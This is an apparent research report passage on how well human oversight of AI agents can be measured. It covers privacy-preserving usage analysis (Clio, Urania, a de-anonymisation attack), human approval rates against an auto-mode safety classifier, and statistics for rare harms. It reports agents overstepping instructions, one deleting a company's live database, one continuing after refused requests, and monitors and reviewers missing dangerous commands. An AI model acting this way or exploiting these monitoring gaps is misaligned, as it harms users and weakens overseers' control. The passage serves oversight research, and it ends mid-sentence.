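Published tools are more useful as an early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This increase gives a financial regulator a reason to ask banks for transaction data, although it does not show that agents made more payments. Tracking published tools also covers public tools that people connect to privately run models. It will become less informative if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

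### What developers and organisations report

Asking people is the simplest way to learn about oversight that leaves no trace in logs or download counts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

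Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at the logs tended to skim them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that experienced users move from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. Both findings could still be right. Some of the developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Stopping the agent at that point would count as an interruption in Anthropic's data even if nobody had been watching closely. The interviews also predate the period Anthropic studied, and people may watch more closely when they give an agent longer tasks.

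Review after the fact was the most common subject of the interviews, and developers varied widely in how thoroughly they did it. One developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had followed its plan. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and that it all "looked legit".

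A log might record that developer's acceptance of the code but not their inexperience with the language, which came up in the interview only because the developer mentioned it. Logs record the same kinds of events for everyone, whereas people being interviewed forget routine checks and may describe their best habits as their usual ones. Interviews are better for learning why someone did something, and they can cover work done in other programs or away from the computer.

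Interviews have selection effects too. Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble recruiting developers at other companies, who hesitated because of confidentiality agreements. Their sample may therefore miss some of the same sensitive work that zero-retention agreements keep out of provider data.

Surveys cover more organisations in less detail. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20. *How are AI agents used?* cites its finding that 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

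A survey can find that most firms restrict their agents even when logs show agents working for 45 minutes at a time, because the survey measures the share of firms rather than the share of agent activity. Suppose 68 of 100 firms limit their agents to ten steps and each run 100 jobs a day, while the other 32 each run 1,000 jobs of 100 steps. The restricted agents would then take only about 2% of all steps.

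Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 84% claimed visibility into how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article's advice comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company, and companies that sell protection benefit from alarming figures. The figures are at most a reason to investigate, but the gap between the two answers is worth pursuing because an auditor could check it directly by picking some of an agent's actions at random and asking the organisation to produce the records.

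### How far consequential actions have spread

Provider data and outside sources both show that software work is the most common use of agents. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and servers for software and other IT work account for 90% of downloads in the MCP study. The download share is probably too high, because most people who install packages from NPM and PyPI are developers. On Smithery, which also counts some uses of remotely hosted servers, the share was about 80%.

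Action tools make up 65% of downloads, but only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's data seemed irreversible. These figures are compatible because an action such as editing a file is usually easy to undo. Neither figure measures the potential for serious harm.

The two studies disagree more substantially about where the high-stakes actions are. In the MCP study, finance has far more action tools than the overall pattern across occupations would predict. Anthropic's riskiest clusters tended to involve security work as well as finance and medicine. The occupational scores rate systems administration as medium-stakes, so a tool that can delete a company's live database gets a medium rating, even though PocketOS lost its database that way. Anthropic's method of judging each call in context is better suited to finding such cases, although security tests probably inflate its results.

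Provider data and outside sources both suggest that agents are gaining opportunities to affect live systems. A growing share of Claude Code sessions involved operating software, and developers increasingly downloaded tools that let agents control browsers and computers. *How are AI agents used?* proposes tracking the share of real financial transactions that agents carry out, which would be a more direct measure. This measure could include agents built on any model, whatever records the provider kept, but only if banks could tell agents' payments from people's.

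## How privacy protection limits what can be seen

A provider's privacy rules may stop its own researchers from reading the records it holds. The researchers instead work from descriptions that an AI model writes, and the system leaves out details that could identify a person or company. This protects customers, but it can also hide a danger that comes from a single customer.

### How Clio works

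Anthropic's Clio is the best documented of these systems. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns raw conversations into general patterns:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to omit names and other private details. Ordinary code works out simpler features, such as the number of messages.
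2. A second model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups, called clusters.
3. Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. These minimums are its aggregation thresholds.
4. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description. It too has instructions to omit private details.
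5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Analysts see only the remaining descriptions and their counts, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84%, on the material that matters most for safety, a second set of conversations about harmful topics such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

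In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

These results date from 2024 and an older generation of Claude models. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The 2024 accuracy tests covered only questions about a conversation's topic, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), so they don't measure how well the tool judges a model's behaviour.

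A risk analyst needs that second kind of judgement, but it can predictably overstate problems. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. Cluster descriptions also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster. Anthropic therefore advises against using these clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Fixed categories with a "not applicable" option are better for that purpose.

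Privacy protection makes such mistakes hard to find, because nobody can check a doubtful label against the conversation. In the pilot, the outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had caused the model to answer incorrectly.

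The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of agents' tool calls seemed irreversible. The studies' different units and definitions could explain the whole gap, but no outsider can read samples from both datasets to check.

### What a minimum group size removes

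The February study left out small clusters, so tasks performed by only a few customers do not appear in it, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote.

A cluster with too few customers is hidden however many calls it contains. Suppose the minimum is 20 customers, and one water company uses an agent to adjust the chemicals in a city's supply. Even if that agent makes 5,000 of the million calls in a sample, its cluster would not appear in the report, while a cluster of 200 calls from 25 customers who tidy spreadsheets could. The water company's calls might still count towards an overall figure such as the 0.8%, but readers would not learn that the deployment exists.

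The minimum applies to the customers in the sample, so it can also remove fairly widespread tasks. If 100 hospitals use the same kind of agent and each accounts for one in ten million calls, each has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million calls. About ten would appear, and a minimum of 20 customers would remove the group.

Anthropic merges some small clusters instead of dropping them. This keeps the calls in the published data, but a merged cluster can have a low average risk even if a few of its calls are dangerous.

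Each study in the pilot drew its own random sample from its own period. This makes it harder to identify anyone by combining studies, but it also prevents an analyst from following one deployment as its owner gradually gives it more access.

Providers could reduce the problem by publishing the total number of calls in clusters suppressed for falling below the threshold, and the spread of risk scores among them, provided that the total covered enough customers. Readers could then at least judge whether the missing part was large and whether it looked dangerous. Anthropic already reports something similar for the clusters that its staff redacted or removed by hand in the pilot. In the data for METR, one of the three outside groups, these made up 1.8% of clusters and 2.96% of conversations.

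### A formal limit on detecting one user

A threshold does not guarantee privacy, because someone who knows how many conversations a study covered can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. Differential privacy offers a guarantee by adding carefully chosen random noise to limit how much one person's data can change the published result.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes an extra record. For any set of possible results *E*, the system must satisfy

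**Pr(result in *E*, with the record) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(result in *E*, without it) + δ**

and the same inequality must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, which can be set to zero here.

Now let the record be everything that one user did. An analyst wants to know whether a particular dangerous user is in the data and can see only the published result. Any test the analyst devises amounts to choosing a set *E* of results that will raise an alarm. The chance of an alarm when the user is absent is the false-alarm rate, α. The chance of an alarm when the user is present is the test's power. Substituting these into the definition gives

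**power ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × α**

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the power is at most 2.7%, so the analyst would miss the dangerous user at least 97% of the time. An alarm would also be weak evidence, since it could multiply the odds that the user is present by at most 2.7. Odds of one to 1,000 would rise to no more than 2.7 to 1,000.

This limit applies to every possible test of the published result, so a better algorithm or a more skilled analyst cannot get around it. The only way to relax it is to weaken the privacy protection. With the same false-alarm rate, the ceiling is 7.4% at ε = 2 and 55% at ε = 4. At ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer constrains the test.

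The limit is also specific to the unit the system protects. If five users take part in the same harmful activity, the inequality has to be applied once for each user, so e<sup>ε</sup> becomes e<sup>5ε</sup>. With ε = 1, that factor exceeds 100, and the formula places no useful limit on detecting the group.

Harm spread over many users therefore stays visible. Suppose a provider publishes the number of users whose agents deleted data by mistake, counting each user once, and adds the noise that a common method prescribes for ε = 1. More than 99% of the time, the noise would change the count by at most five. Readers would learn a true count of 1,000 almost exactly, but they could hardly tell a count of one from zero.

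### What Urania loses

Urania, developed at Google, applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. Like Clio, it summarises conversations and groups them into clusters, but it adds noise both when choosing the cluster centres and when measuring the cluster sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a final model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. That model receives no conversations, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on a model's ability to recognise private details.

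Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They checked how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below add up the ε of its four private steps, including the creation of the keyword list:

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
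| 5 | 7.8% |

The strictest setting in this test lost most of the topics, leaving about 300 clusters compared with about 3,700 at the loosest private setting. Yet even the strictest setting gives much weaker privacy protection than ε = 1, the value that gives the 2.7% limit.

Liu and colleagues blame much of this loss on their clustering method, so a better one might keep more topics at the same ε. They could not determine which topics had disappeared, though they suspect that the method systematically excludes some types of conversation. A reader might not notice that rare uses are missing, because the summaries can still describe common ones well. When a model compared Urania's summaries with the non-private ones, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time.

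Urania also protects single conversations, while the limit derived above assumes protection of whole users. For a user with ten conversations in the data, the guarantee is ten times weaker, as measured by ε. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work. Google has since applied Urania to real prompts about image generation and editing in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

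Privacy-preserving methods can also hide how risks combine. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer differentially private method, notes that most earlier work publishes each attribute separately. Suppose a report lists 0.8% of calls as irreversible and 27% as having no apparent human involvement. The share of calls with both properties could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. A risk analyst needs the combined figure, but combining attributes divides the data into smaller groups, which noise and thresholds affect most.

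### Leaks from informal protection

Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy hard to apply to free-text descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of protection and expected that if one missed a detail, another would catch it.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that expectation on a locally built copy of Clio. The targets were 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed in turn with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, added conversations to the data, and tried to learn the disease from Clio's descriptions.

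With Claude models running the copy, the best attack identified the correct disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious attacker answered only when a description revealed the disease. This attacker gave an answer for 17% of targets with Claude models and 65% with Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and was nearly always right.

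Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious attack on the Claude copy worked on 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000.

The privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which Annamalai and colleagues had extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. It treated age, gender and symptoms as generic information, although together they could single out a person. This weakens the 2024 result, because the auditor would also have missed such combinations in Clio's own privacy test.

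Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because it reveals a study's sampling period only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published clusters, and they identified no one.

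Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit started from published data and so did not rule out their attack. Outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The experiment gave the attacker a small dataset that included all of the planted conversations, so its success rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary Claude user. But it shows that the layers can all fail at once, and the audit cannot rule out such a failure.

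Differential privacy gave better protection. Annamalai and colleagues ran the cautious attack on a version of Urania with ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting, and the attacker's answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models. At ε = 50 they were right 58% to 100% of the time. Part of the protection came from error, because the noise sometimes made Urania report a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. The same kind of error could lead a safety analyst to look for a dangerous use that does not exist.

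Strengthening informal privacy systems also limits what researchers can see. The Imperial College team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person or organisation. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. If a minimum rose from 20 users to 200, a risky practice shared by 150 people would no longer appear in the results.

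Protecting privacy in published statistics makes rare dangers harder to find. A system that reliably hides a user's private medical history will usually also hide a uniquely dangerous deployment, because both are facts about one user and neither thresholds nor noise can distinguish between them.

### Separating research from enforcement

The dilemma applies only to people who depend on the protected output. A provider that holds the original records can run a second system for safety, with weaker anonymity and tighter access controls. Anthropic does this and tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that results from the safety version can be linked to individual accounts.

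As Tamkin and colleagues described it in 2024, the safety version omitted the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy audit. Only a few authorised staff could see the results. When a cluster looked suspicious, designated staff could read conversations flagged for breaking the rules, in a secure environment. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, because it might include an innocent user. Even this system did not cover some customers with zero-retention agreements.

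Clio found abuse that nobody could have recognised from a single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable, but the accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Some of these requests were worded differently enough that a simple text search would miss them, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

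In October 2024, Anthropic also used Clio when it released a model that could operate a computer. It had tested the model beforehand but did not expect the tests to have found every problem, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude controlled a computer. Staff used the results to adjust safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules. Of the published examples, this is the closest to monitoring agents, although Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many problems Clio found or missed.

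Clio can also expose weaknesses in other monitors. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with a separate model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. In a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. They also wrongly flagged job applications and discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Engineers can use such clusters to correct a classifier's systematic errors.

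All of these successes involved patterns that recurred across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and removing the thresholds does not change that. Clustering puts an unusual conversation in a group with the ones it most resembles, and the group's description reflects what most of them have in common. So privacy rules are only part of the reason rare cases disappear. To find them, a provider needs a monitor that evaluates each conversation or agent session separately, and people who can review the ones it flags.

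Separating the two systems also limits what passes between them. When a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company sends the aggregated results to its safety team. Those results omit small clusters, so the team can learn about common violations from them but not about a unique one. The safety team's own findings stay confidential unless the company publishes them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an absence of reported cases means there were none.

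A provider could publish a yearly count of the serious cases its reviewers confirmed, with random noise added to protect the customers involved. The noise would change a count of 40 only slightly, but it would hide a single catastrophe. The public would learn of that case only if someone disclosed it individually.

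## Whether human approval is a safeguard

By default, Claude Code originally asked for the user's permission before running most commands. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so users have no prompts to approve.

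Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without thinking. That may be true, but it cannot be inferred from the approval rate.

### What an approval rate measures

Suppose two users each receive 1,000 approval prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands. The first user rejects all ten, plus 20 safe commands that had better alternatives. The second rejects 30 prompts at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous commands. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

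In general,

**rejection rate = dangerous share × share of dangerous requests rejected + safe share × share of safe requests rejected**

Vigilance is the share of dangerous requests that users reject, but the published figure is the approval rate for all requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a user who goes from rejecting none of the dangerous ones to rejecting all of them raises the overall rejection rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93% in March 2026. The rise to 97% could mean that users became more careless or that Claude proposed fewer questionable commands.

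Users also change which requests reach them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Such rules mostly remove prompts that the user would have approved anyway. The approval rate on the remaining prompts can therefore fall, which makes the user look stricter even though they are checking less.

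The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users can push back. But people can disagree with a plan over taste or scope, which seldom happens with a command to run the tests.

Developers describe mixed habits in reviewing agents' permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 20.6% approving by default, and 33.6% becoming less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, they pay more attention to these requests than an overall approval rate would suggest, although people tend to overstate their own care.

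Careful reading may not be enough if the approval prompt is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both). The reports leave out cases where a user stopped the damage, so they can't show how often review fails.

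A refusal is also ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Each refusal would appear in a log as a successful intervention.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring vigilance requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic knew this in its experiment because each paid tester saw exactly one clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

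| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval added very little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. The commands that one safeguard missed were therefore harder for the other to catch, and multiplying the two miss rates would understate the chance that both fail.

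Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and it fits what developers report. A selection effect may also contribute, since testers who approve quickly get through more prompts and could make up a larger share of the late group.

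The figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so a developer with a live database at stake might read more closely. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline. Random error is a smaller concern, at about two percentage points either way.

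Anthropic was also testing its own product, on commands it chose, and it profits when agents run for hours without stopping. Simon Willison (2026), a developer, accepted on his blog that constantly asking users for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode would have let through and asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

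In an earlier test, which Anthropic reported in March, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused the action at the time, so people do sometimes catch such mistakes. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. In August, it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

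People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. One, for example, publicly announced that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of these seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

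The two experiments differ in many ways. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants saw only 18 of them. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly innocuous, such as phoning the airport, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. But frequency may be the difference that matters most for rare disasters. Unrequested actions made up 39% of what Yan's participants saw, which regularly reminded them that the assistant could overstep. Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to find in a whole session. If rarity explains much of the gap, people will do worst on the requests that could lead to a catastrophe, because those are the rarest.

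Yan's study also shows how a record of approvals can mislead. Another group of 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval, so an analyst who counted human involvement would find it in 90% of the failures.

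### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was about as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

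These are shares of flagged sessions, and the risk to an ordinary user depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged. With invented flag rates, the order can reverse:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Serious unrequested harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with such harm, per million sessions | 63 | 80 |

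The order reverses if auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. This is possible because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do something suspicious. If the flag rates were equal, auto mode would keep its full advantage. Publishing both rates would show whether the order reverses, but neither mode's figures would include harm in sessions that were never flagged.

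Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual review because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. The bias can also run the other way. An auto mode session that lasts longer probably gets more done, so its harm would look lower per unit of work than per session.

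The experiment avoids both problems because every dangerous command was tested against both safeguards. But the commands were artificial, and the participants had nothing at stake. The flagged sessions involved real work, but the comparison between groups is weak. The two results agree, which gives some reason to believe that auto mode catches more than a typical user does. Neither result measures the rate of serious harm under either system.

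### A break in the record

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users who had already set a different default kept it. Anthropic planned to switch its business and cloud customers later, and in late October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions of Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code.

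The share of actions that people approve will fall as a result, whatever happens to risk. Suppose people made 80% of permission decisions before the change and make 20% after it, with the classifier making the rest and missing 11% of dangerous commands:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by people | 80% | 20% |
| Dangerous commands missed, if people catch 13.6% | 71% | 26% |
| Dangerous commands missed, if people catch 95% | 6% | 10% |

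A chart of human approval would show only the first row. Safety improves greatly if real users are like Anthropic's testers, and gets worse if they are as careful as approval rules assume. For the many sessions that previously ran with no checks, the change improves safety in either case, as long as the user accepts the new default.

Other measures also aren't comparable before and after the change in default. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Part of that increase comes from removing the prompts, so adding it to Anthropic's earlier chart of lengthening turns would wrongly suggest that agents had taken on work nine times as long.

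The few prompts that still reach people will also include a larger share of questionable requests, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A drop in the approval rate from 97% to 80% could then reflect this new mix, even if people review requests as carefully as before. The default also changed on different dates for different products and customers, so analysts can't use a single date to split the data into before and after.

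### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users in Anthropic's February study gave fewer approvals but interrupted Claude more often, so Anthropic does not regard fewer approvals as less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as showing that oversight changes form with experience and does not disappear. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work.

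This view matches how people supervise other skilled work, and nobody has shown constant approval to be safer. But interruptions are as ambiguous as approvals. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also reports that among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. It interprets the drop as a sign that people trusted the agent more and got better results. If more interruptions can indicate good oversight and fewer can indicate a good agent, the count alone is weak evidence of either.

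In the same survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Many of these people must also have said that they interrupt agents, since the two shares add up to more than 100%. The same person can evidently monitor one task closely and another only a little.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people catch when they are free to supervise as they like. They gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code that passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five.

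Their results also do not support the idea that experience with agents makes people better supervisors. People who had used agents more did no better than those who had used them less. Knowing the subject does seem to have helped, since advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. The groups were small (seven advanced programmers and six beginners), and a faulty function in a laboratory task is less alarming than a command to delete a database.

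Participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, and their keyboards were idle for a larger share of that time. They may have been reading or thinking. An analyst who measured supervision by counting messages, edits and interruptions would have missed any such reading or thinking, and could not have told from a log of idle time whether someone was reading carefully or had left the room.

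Even someone watching closely may have almost no time to interrupt an agent, as when one deleted PocketOS's database in a single call. Monitoring works best when harm builds up over several steps, or when something delays the dangerous one. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, therefore argue that where checkpoints are placed matters more than how many there are, and that they belong just before actions that are consequential or hard to undo. Of the 63 public papers and documents on agents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints were. Outsiders can often learn that a system keeps a log, but not whether anyone could have acted on it in time.

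In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more pessimistically that overseeing agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. A stream of prompts tires people. Over a longer period, they also get less practice at the work they delegate, so they understand less of what they are approving. They are then poorly prepared to handle the agent's rare failures, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge identified in industrial automation in 1983.

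Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals can weaken oversight further if developers use them to train or evaluate agents. An approval from a tired user who accepts a confident summary looks the same as one from an alert user who has checked the work. Training on these approvals would favour plans that are easy to skim, which users would approve even more readily. The approval rate would then rise as oversight deteriorated. They present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

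Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they argue, whereas an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a plan that the person must also keep track of. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, because reading them takes more of the attention that reviewers are already running out of. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

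The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for a lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, and a rest might reverse it. Much of the evidence for lasting loss comes from other kinds of automation, from people's own accounts or from early studies of chatbots.

The two sides partly agree about approval prompts. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need judgement. They disagree about whether people who stop approving each action still watch well enough to make a difference, and neither approval rates nor interruption rates can show whether they do.

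The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose include planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, and checking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant. They warn that both are forms of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Planted errors would nonetheless provide a known number of requests that should be stopped, which approval rates lack. A company that inserted 500 harmless imitations of dangerous requests into a year of real work could report the share that its staff stopped.

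## What statistics can say about rare and heavy-tailed harm

To estimate how often agents attempt dangerous actions in real work, analysts have to count failures, because planted requests can only show how often people catch such actions. For the most serious kinds of failure, the count is often zero. A count of zero still rules out some failure rates, and which ones depends on the number of sessions, the quality of detection, and whether failures tend to happen together.

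### The rule of three

Suppose every session has the same small chance *p* of a particular failure, independently of the others. The chance that *n* sessions all avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

**(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

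**upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n***

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

After a million sessions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three per million. At that rate, the next hundred million sessions would produce about 300 failures. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, and the record is consistent with all of these rates.

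The bound tightens as *n* grows, but exposure grows too. A year without failures is consistent with about three failures in another year of equal use, whether the service handled a thousand sessions or a billion. If use grows tenfold, it is consistent with about 30. A provider would need 300 years without a catastrophe to show by counting alone that one happens less than once a century at constant use.

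### Missed failures

The rule assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore tells readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If monitoring catches only a share of failures, the chance that a session adds one to the record is *p* × sensitivity, and the bound becomes

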